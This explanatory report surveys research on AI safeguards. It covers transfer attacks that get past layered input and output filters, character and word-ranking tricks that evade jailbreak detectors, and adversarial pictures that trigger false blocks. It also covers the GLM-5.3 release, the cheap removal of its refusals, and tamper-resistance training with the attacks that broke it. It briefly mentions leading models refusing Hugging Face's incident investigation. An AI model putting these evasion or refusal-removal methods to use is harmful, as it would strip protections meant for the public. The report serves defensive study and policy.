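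The 33% figure may also slightly overstate what an attacker could achieve. To save time, the researchers chose among their prepared texts by trying them on each of the target's filters separately, which a real attacker could not do. They expect an attacker could make the same choice by testing the texts on the whole pipeline, but this would take extra queries.

The transferred attack would also fail against an output filter that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. The text that got the answer past the output filter came at the end, so a filter that checks during writing would reach the harmful part first. The researchers tried putting this text at the beginning, but could not get that version to transfer. However, users may see the opening of a harmful answer before such a filter stops it, and could piece together the rest over several attempts.

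The researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline as a whole refused 15% of harmless requests. Few real services could tolerate that many refusals, and practical thresholds would let more attacks through. However, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the group's summary of the work, notes that the models were probably much smaller than commercial ones, and that the filters lacked the extensive training data that companies generate for theirs. The group also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, then leading commercial models, by attacking their safeguards one component at a time.

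### Borrowing an open filter's word rankings

An attacker can also use an open filter to find which words to change. Suppose the filter gives a message a score of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 without the third word but only to 0.88 without the fifth. The third word evidently matters more, so it is the better one to replace. A closed filter with a threshold of 0.5 would return "blocked" in all three cases, so the attacker could not tell which word matters more.

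*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. Five were open. The closed one, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, reported only whether it had detected an attack. The researchers used an open detector from the company Protect AI to rank the words in each text, altered the texts with eight existing methods, and tried the altered texts on Microsoft's system.

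The borrowed rankings improved seven of the eight methods on prompt injections, and the average success rate rose from about 64% to 70%. On jailbreaks they improved six of the eight, but the average rose only from 13.0% to 14.6%. With 78 jailbreak prompts, that is a difference of about one prompt, which is too small to show much. Microsoft's system had missed 41% of the unaltered injections, so the alterations account for only part of the 64%.

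Changing how the characters were written, which requires no model, worked better on jailbreaks than any of these methods. Such changes got an average of 60% of jailbreaks and 72% of injections past Microsoft's system. An operator should therefore fix this weakness before worrying about borrowed rankings. It seems fixable, since the same changes got 77% of injections past the first version of Protect AI's detector but only 20% past the second. Hackett and colleagues told all the developers about the weaknesses before publishing.

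### Harmless pictures that set off the filter

Some attackers may want a filter to block things it should allow. This resembles the framing attack on NeuralHash, but the aim can be simply to make a service useless. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*) used text that made safeguards reject legitimate requests. Victims could remove the threat by inspecting the software and configuration files on their own computers.

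Pictures are easier to spread. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uses a filter's weights to slightly alter an ordinary photograph, such as one of a parked van. The photograph still looks the same to a person, but the filter computes numbers from it that resemble those for violent or sexual pictures. The attacker posts it online. When someone downloads it and asks an image-editing service to paint the van red, the service's filter blocks the request.

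The attacker cannot know what the user will ask for, so the picture has to set off the filter whatever text comes with it. Shi and colleagues altered 200 everyday pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, and tested them with realistic requests, such as questions about the picture or instructions to edit it. Four open filters wrongly blocked between 76% and 86% of the altered pictures, depending on the filter and the collection of pictures, compared with at most 0.4% of the originals. When the limit was halved to 8 steps, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision still blocked about 80%.

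The attacker could also choose which category of harm the filter assigned. By imitating only pictures from one category, the researchers got Llama Guard 3 Vision to label harmless pictures as violent crimes 81% of the time and as sex-related crimes 80% of the time.

Operators can process pictures before the filter checks them, but in one test this made the attack only somewhat less successful. The attack succeeded 78% of the time without processing, 71% after compression, 67% after blurring and 61% after smoothing.

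Using a different filter helped far more. Fewer than 4% of the pictures prepared for one filter set off another. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the filters using different networks to turn a picture into numbers. They add that this might suit a competitor, who could disrupt a rival's service without affecting their own. The attack therefore depends on having the right filter's weights much more than the transferred version of STACK does, and publishing the weights gives them to the attacker.

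### Two layers that each stop 90%

The operator of a service may use two different filters in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Suppose each stops 90% of harmful requests and an attacker sends 1,000. The first lets 100 through. If the second stops 90% of those, 10 remain, and together the filters have stopped 99%.

But the second filter's 90% is its average across all harmful requests, and the 100 that got past the first may be unusually hard to recognise. If the second filter stops only half of them, 50 remain and the two filters together have stopped 95% of the original 1,000. If both filters miss the same 100 requests, the second stops no additional ones.

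Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ is 0 if the filters fail independently, and 1 if they have the same miss rate and always fail together. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the pair stops exactly 99% only if ρ is 0.

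| Correlation ρ | Harmful requests that pass both, out of 1,000 | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.43 | 49 | 95% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% |

The middle row uses a correlation from real AI classifiers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if they had failed independently. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

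One of the judges worked much better with a list of 174 fixed rules. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but the judge and the rules together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. When Yang extended the list, it missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions on its own, but a panel of three judges would have stopped all the additional actions it caught anyway.

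Nobody in this test was trying to get past the rules, so their apparent strength as a partner for an AI classifier may not hold against an attacker. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of a set of actions from areas they did not cover.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers who knew the defences. They put seven layers of defence around Vicuna, a small open-weight chat model, and tested each layer separately and all seven together. One attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards and 3% of the time with a Llama Guard-style safety classifier. Five of the other six layers made no measurable difference. The classifier let through 19% of a second kind of attack, in which an AI model rewrote its own prompts, so a filter's measured strength applies only to the kind of attack tested.

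They also used the separate results to predict how the layers would perform together. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than predicted. The layers also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, against a predicted 60%. These prompts came from collections meant to provoke false refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but every added layer adds false refusals of its own. If two filters each block a different 2% of harmless requests, together they block 4%.

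### What the operator can change

McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to hide which layer refused a request. Refusals should look the same whether they come from a filter or from the main model, which operators can achieve, for instance, by having the main model write all of them. Timing can also reveal the layer, since a request that the input filter stops may get a faster reply. Operators can prevent this by running each request through every layer, even after one has blocked it. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.

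The extra computing is small if few requests are blocked and the rest go through every layer anyway. It is larger for a company that, like OpenAI, runs a small classifier on everything and a large one only on what looks suspicious. Uniform refusals also make things harder for honest users, because a person whose harmless question is refused cannot tell whether to reword it or complain about a faulty filter. The fall from 71% to 33% suggests that hiding the layer is worthwhile, but the researchers also prepared the two attacks differently, so hiding the layer may not explain the whole fall.

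Transfer is harder to prevent. The advice is to restrict access to the filters and avoid exposing them, or closely related models, as open weights or through a public moderation service. Operators should also make their filters meaningfully different from any stand-in an attacker could use, by fine-tuning them on private data or building them from an unpublished base model. McKenzie and colleagues think classifiers in general could be improved through larger models, more varied training data and perhaps combinations of several classifiers. They want developers to test pipelines with attacks designed to get through several layers, because their own pipeline would have kept its score of 0% without such attacks.

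For most operators, the affordable way to follow this advice is to privately fine-tune a public classifier, but that may not be enough. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned chat models inherit weaknesses from the public models they come from. A gradient attack prepared only on the public model succeeded against its fine-tuned versions 9% to 40% of the time on average, depending on the public model. The paper's own attack also used other fine-tuned versions, which an attacker could make at home, and succeeded 63% to 89% of the time. Neither test involved safety classifiers. The pictures that set off only one filter are more encouraging, but those filters processed images with different networks, and a private fine-tune might keep the public classifier's network. To get that benefit, an operator should probably start from a less common model.

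An unpublished filter also becomes less secret as people query it, because the answers reveal what it blocks. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used commercial chatbots' answers to train a close imitation of the chatbots' filtering behavior, for less than $85 in query fees.

If every operator followed the advice to keep filters private, small forums would have no classifier to download and outsiders would have none to check. McKenzie and colleagues were mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse of the most capable models, where the case for secrecy is strongest. A company can also publish one filter and rely on another, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard and its internal Safety Reasoner. Outsiders can't easily judge whether those two differ enough for this to work, since OpenAI used the same general method for both.

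Rate limits and account bans work best against attackers who have to practise on the service itself. They would have made the first version of STACK, which used hundreds of thousands of trial requests, very difficult. The transferred version needs at most 40 attempts per harmful request, and McKenzie and colleagues consider it less likely to attract attention. But most of those attempts may fail, so suspending accounts after five blocked requests would stop some of these attacks early, at least until the attacker opens another account. There is little direct evidence on how much such limits help. McKenzie and colleagues attacked their own pipeline, and Hackett and colleagues assumed that the attacker faced no limits.

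Strict bans also require a filter that rarely makes mistakes. At the 15% false-refusal rate in the STACK tests, an innocent user who sends 20 requests can expect three to be blocked. At 1%, the user would have to send 300 requests to expect three blocks. If a service automatically suspends people for uploading "violent crimes", anyone who can make a picture of a parked van set off its filter can get other people's accounts suspended. Human review before a suspension would prevent most of that harm, but the operator has to pay for the reviewers.

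## Refusals built into the weights: the release of GLM-5.3

An operator's filters and bans don't affect people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working cyberattacks by itself. Preventing people from using their own copies for attacks therefore depended on how reliably the model refused.

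### How a model learns to refuse

A language model predicts each token from the request and what it has written so far. It learns to predict accurately in its first and longest stage of training, on enormous amounts of text, and in doing so also learns chemistry, programming and a good deal about how people break into computers.

Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. Before it, a model might begin its answer to a certain harmful request with a refusal 2% of the time. Training on examples of polite refusals might raise that to 98%, but it doesn't delete the knowledge the model would have used to answer.

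Refusal training also mainly changes the start of an answer. Once the model has written the first words of a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically, so training has little left to correct after that. But if the model begins an answer without refusing, it will most likely continue. This is why researchers call refusal training shallow.

In a 2024 paper, Andrew Arditi and colleagues traced refusal largely to one direction in a model's internal signals. These signals are long lists of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer between reading a request and writing the first token. The arithmetic is the same as in a linear filter. Suppose the signal has only two numbers, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses when the score is above 4. A question about how locks work produces the signal (5, −1), which scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1) = 2.2, and the model answers. A request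 for help with burgling a neighbour produces (5, 4), which scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the model refuses. The 5 in both signals represents the subject of locks. Real models don't store a subject in a single number, but the example shows how a model can lose its refusals without losing information about locks.

Researchers later extracted from part of a model a safety classifier that approximates the whole model's decisions to refuse. So even a model without a separate filter contains something like one, and an attacker who has the weights can test attacks on it before using them against somebody else's copy of the model.

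### Testing GLM-5.2 with prompts

Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 by Tsinghua University researchers, released GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

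CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that each required it to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

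The ten tasks didn't mention any malicious purpose, and a security team testing its own browser might ask for the same thing. A refusal that depends on stated intent stops people who reveal a malicious purpose, but an attacker can leave it out of the request.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones. Some of the gap with the American models may come from filters. CAISI tested those models with their developers' additional classifiers switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights.

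All these tests used prompts alone, and CAISI calls the results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It did not test a copy with the refusals removed. CAISI writes that the safeguards of open-weight models, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted". The good results against jailbreaks therefore matter mainly to companies that host GLM-5.2 for customers, who can only send it prompts.

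### Eleven days in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks, including finding security flaws. Z.ai warned that the model was good enough at finding flaws to be risky, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

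Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's case for releasing the weights. Z.ai argued that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It had already written a guide with Concordia AI that stresses that nobody can undo such a release.

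The weights came out on 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence is close to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change a work with almost no conditions.

Six days later, an American start-up was selling access to a version without the refusals. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news outlet, says the company offers it for offensive security work, for attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses, and for testing AI agents. The company says its models still won't write sexual content about children or text about self-harm, so it kept some safeguards, but Z.ai had no say in which ones.

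Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was alarmed that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. The US government had introduced voluntary safety checks for new models that month, but they did not cover open-source ones.

### What it costs to remove the refusals

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

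*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that Anthropic made 50 attempts with each of three techniques, which required different levels of access to GLM-5.3. One that needed only a prompt worked 64% of the time. Another, which relied on control over the model's output that Anthropic doesn't give Claude's users, worked 92% of the time. The third removed GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model then complied in all 50 attempts. Nobody outside Anthropic can remove Claude's refusals this way without first stealing its weights, so the comparison with Claude is partly between two ways of distributing a model. The 64% is the fairer measure of how well Z.ai had trained the refusals, since Anthropic could try the same technique on Claude, and Claude refused.

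The altered model did not refuse in any of the fifty attempts, but in a separate test it still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90% before the change. Its score on science questions did not fall.

Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 GPU hours for this, at a cost of roughly $4,400, or $2 an hour. Many reports put the cost at about $1,200, but that figure comes from a footnote's estimate that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours.

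Most attackers would spend less than the estimated $1,200, because only one person has to pay to remove the refusals and everyone else can download the result. Running the model is the larger obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. An attacker has to rent data-centre hardware, which is easy enough for a criminal group but may deter an amateur.

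How much that attacker gains depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In a test on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show that either is better. On 100 tasks with other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

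CAISI had published a less dramatic assessment on 17 September. It too called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. On the same Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. These scores differ so much from Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit.

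Anthropic has a commercial interest here. Vonk points out that it doesn't publish its own weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that the analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that American fears about open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" also leaves out the time Z.ai spent strengthening the model before the release. But Anthropic isn't the only source for the central finding, because other people removed the refusals within days and put the results online. Fasano and colleagues also concede that GLM-5.3 can help people defend their systems.

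By 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban on open models. The lack of a known attack is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but six weeks is a short time, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

### Thousands of altered models

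GLM-5.3 is one of many models that people have altered in this way. In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the publication Transformer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had found more than 11,000 such models a year earlier by tracing how models on sites like Hugging Face derive from one another and from harmful training data. The lower figure for 2026 doesn't indicate a decline, because a count of tags misses every model whose maker didn't use them. Neither figure measures how many people use these models, or for what.

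Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do these things, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. The same person still offers another version there with the refusals removed, which users can download after accepting some conditions. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed one and not others. This suggests that a maker can keep a model on the site by giving it a more neutral name, without changing the weights.

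Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to a large site offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. His objection seems right to the extent that many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to remove them. Taking a model down doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, but it makes the next copy harder to find.

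People who defend altered models say that most requests a model refuses aren't criminal. Security testers, for example, need working exploits to prove that a flaw matters, and a model that refuses to write them is no use. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Transformer that removal "turns a model into an answering machine" and regards the original refusals as censorship. Arditi, whose research helped make removal possible, feels "a bit torn".

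Hugging Face is the best example of a defender hindered by refusals. According to Axios, the leading American models declined to help it investigate a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, so it used GLM-5.2. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a capable model that will do security work, but a weaker one for removing refusals, because nothing in the account suggests that Hugging Face had to alter GLM-5.2 first.

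In November, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared newer and older releases from several model families and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### What a delay of weeks buys

Z.ai's main precaution was to give security partners access to GLM-5.3 eleven days before everybody else. Anthropic had done this on a larger scale with Mythos Preview, giving the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and never releasing the weights. Those defenders had about four months before anyone could download a model of similar ability, and Z.ai's early access added less than a tenth to that time.

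Defenders' head start thus comes mostly from the gap between closed and open models, which is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

In eleven days, a partner that runs its own servers can use the model to check its code, fix any flaws it finds and install the fixes the same week. A company whose software runs on other people's machines has to write a fix, test it and wait for customers to install it. Apple needed more than five months to ship protection against a single attack on its filters. A hospital or small business that wasn't among the partners doesn't benefit from the delay until a supplier sends it an update, and by then attackers may have the model too. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source code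 could help such users more than the delay did, since the scanning can continue after the release.

The delay also gave Z.ai time to improve the refusals. The improved refusals may still protect people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service, and they stop casual misuse by those who download the model without altering it, but they lasted less than a week against anyone willing to look for an altered copy.

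Waiting also gives a developer a last chance to change its mind. If testers discover before the release that a model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the company can still withhold the weights. How useful this is depends on whether a bad result could really stop the release. Z.ai had set the date in advance and then released the model early, which suggests that only a very bad result would have stopped it.

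OpenAI and Anthropic have no such date. Organisations must register to use the two companies' most capable models for security work, and the companies can reject applicants or cut off customers who abuse their access. The drawback is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Hugging Face needed help during a break-in, when there is little time to apply for permission, and it got that help from a model it could download.

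## Training that is meant to resist tampering

GLM-5.3's refusals kept it from helping attackers for less than a week after Z.ai released it. Researchers have been looking for a way to publish weights whose safeguards are harder to train away. They call this property tamper resistance, where tampering means changing a model's weights or internal signals to undo its safeguards.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious. Researchers usually measure that work in training steps. In each step, a program calculates the gradient on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

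Overwriting a model's weights with random numbers would make it perfectly resistant to tampering but useless. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets four conditions for a defence. It should increase the number of steps an attacker needs, leave the model about as good at ordinary tasks as before, work against harmful examples the developer never saw, and still let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

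### TAR: rehearsing the attack

The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) used it mainly to block knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. The developer trains the model until texts on the forbidden subject produce random internal signals, while also training it on other texts to preserve the rest of its knowledge. This works until someone fine-tunes the model. On a test of biosecurity questions, a model with only this safeguard scored 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought its accuracy back up to 61.6% on average.

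The rest of the training consists of two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the program simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps, for example on forbidden texts. It then measures how much the copy has recovered. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, discards the copy and starts again. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times.

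The program looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over such attacks. D_TR is a collection of texts on the forbidden subject, and L_TR is low if the attack has failed. D_retain is a collection of ordinary texts, and L_retain is low if the model still predicts these well and its internal signals stay close to what they were before the simulated attacks. λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts, and were 4 and 1 in the biosecurity version.

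Tamirisa and colleagues designed L_TR to reward the model for being uncertain about forbidden texts after an attack. They measured uncertainty as entropy. If a model has to choose among four possible tokens and gives each a probability of 25%, the entropy is about 1.39. If it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. L_TR is the entropy with a minus sign, so minimising it pushes the attacked copy towards an even guess, while the attacker's fine-tuning pushes it to be confident about the right token. Earlier researchers had rewarded the model for predicting forbidden texts badly after an attack, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that with this approach the attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again.

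In principle, the outer loop needs to know how each original weight affects the result of all 64 steps, which is too expensive to calculate for billions of weights. TAR instead calculates the gradient of L_TR at the attacked copy and applies it to the original. Suppose one weight is 5 and the simulated attack moves it to 3. At 3, the gradient of L_TR is −2, so a higher weight would hinder the attack. The gradient of L_retain at 5 is 3, so a lower weight would help with ordinary texts. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

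5 − 0.1 × (4 × (−2) + 1 × 3) = 5.5.

The weight moves in the direction that hinders the attack, but the second term makes the move smaller. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the second term would have been larger than the first, and the weight would have fallen to 4.9.

The real model showed the same trade-off. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 62.5% to 54.7%, and attacks then restored its biosecurity accuracy to 35.2% rather than 39.9%. The undefended model scored 67.3% on general knowledge.

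### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, using up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They reported the model's average accuracy after the attacks on questions that test expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind, not the dangerous knowledge itself.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other defence after attack |
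|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

General knowledge scores fell by 10.6 percentage points on average across the three versions. In a separate test, Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals, with much less success. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

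TAR's resistance depended heavily on which attacks were simulated during its training. A two-stage attack that fine-tunes on ordinary texts before forbidden ones restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% when training had left that attack out, but only to 29.7% when training had included it. This is encouraging for a developer who can guess what attackers will try, but attackers can read the paper and look for an attack that the training didn't cover. TAR already did worse against a popular method that needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

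Honest users could still fine-tune the model. Training on economics texts raised its economics accuracy by 5 points and its biosecurity accuracy by only 2. However, fine-tuning on data that includes the forbidden subject can ruin the model for other tasks too, and a medical laboratory might find it hard to keep that subject out of its data.

### Noise and self-destruction

Representation noising, or RepNoise, doesn't rehearse attacks. Rosati and colleagues tried to remove the information that an attacker would build on, by minimising

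ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

The first term is the model's error on harmless text. The second measures how far its internal signals for harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces this distance in every layer. The third is the model's error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases it. Rosati and colleagues found that increasing this error alone did little. They suspect that this training leaves the structure of the internal signals intact, so fine-tuning can quickly put them back to use.

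Researchers attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by training it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. A classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. With 10,000 examples, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The defended model never scored above 0.13.

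SEAM, a self-destructing defence from 2025, lets an attacker fine-tune the model to do harm but makes that training ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain how it works in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM's training minimises the cosine similarity between the gradient of the model's error on harmful text and the gradient of its error on ordinary text, so that the two point in opposite directions. If the harmful gradient is (3, 4), the ordinary one might become (−3, −4). An attacker reduces the error on harmful text by moving against (3, 4), which is the direction in which the error on ordinary text rises fastest, so the model gets worse at everything else the more it is trained to do harm. The defence works only against attackers who fine-tune the model.

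### Reversed by small changes

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in tests with 28 attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on the models that the developers of TAR and RepNoise had released.

The original RepNoise test fed the attacker's examples to the model in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR five times each. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and the third had restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best run of each exceeded 60%. A real attacker can also repeat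 an attack and keep the best result.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a fault that had hidden this variation. A software library had been overriding their random settings, so the tests shuffled the data only in orders that had already occurred in the attacks simulated during training. With the fault corrected, TAR consistently withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning, but at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the order of the data. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

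Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR worked when it did. The gradients in the first few steps of an attack were so large that the resulting updates probably wrecked the attacker's copy of the model. An attack that started with smaller updates avoided this and succeeded reliably. TAR had apparently made the model harder to start training, which is a much smaller obstacle than removing its knowledge would have been.

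Neither defence had removed the knowledge. If a model lacks some information, training on unrelated data cannot restore it. But fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely brought back its harmful answers, and fine-tuning the TAR model on the ordinary texts it was meant to retain brought back much of its biosecurity accuracy. Even without tampering, one early TAR model's score rose from about 25% on plainly formatted questions to more than 45% on the same questions in Llama's usual chat format.

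TAR's developers traced that last flaw to biology texts that had slipped into the ordinary training data, and retrained the model without them. The new version no longer showed the flaw in the chat format, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 4.8%, down from 74.4% before TAR. It also complied with more requests for help with other kinds of harm, 32.2% of those in one collection, up from 22.2%.

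The original paper also reported its results in a way that made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 attacks on the biosecurity version, 20 were variants of one method with the same data, and only two used the low-compute add-on method, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model's accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%. The defence would look almost completely successful, even though any attacker who tried the right method would get 70%.

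### TamperBench: harm gained against ability lost

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to prevent such problems. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal signals while it ran. For each attack on each model, they searched through 40 settings for the one that did the most damage.

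A harm score from 0 to 1 measures whether the tampered model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. This score can mislead because a model may still comply after it has lost much of its knowledge. When the researchers chose attack settings for the harm score alone, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a hard general test from 59% to 18%. So they counted a setting only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous accuracy, which meant that a model that started at 60% had to stay at or above 54%.

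Even with this limit, at least one attack raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Among undefended models, Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models had slightly lower harm scores than the versions without chat training. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, and its counterpart averaged 0.84. In the Llama family, the chat versions had higher scores, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

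Of the five defended models, only the one with TAR had a clearly lower worst-case harm score, at about 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the same model undefended. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of this difference came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Since the 90% rule compares each model with its own earlier score, a harm score of 0.76 for this model probably means less practical help for an attacker than the same score for an undamaged one.

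Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of them reduced Llama's general accuracy to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, and its average harm score still reached at least 0.70.

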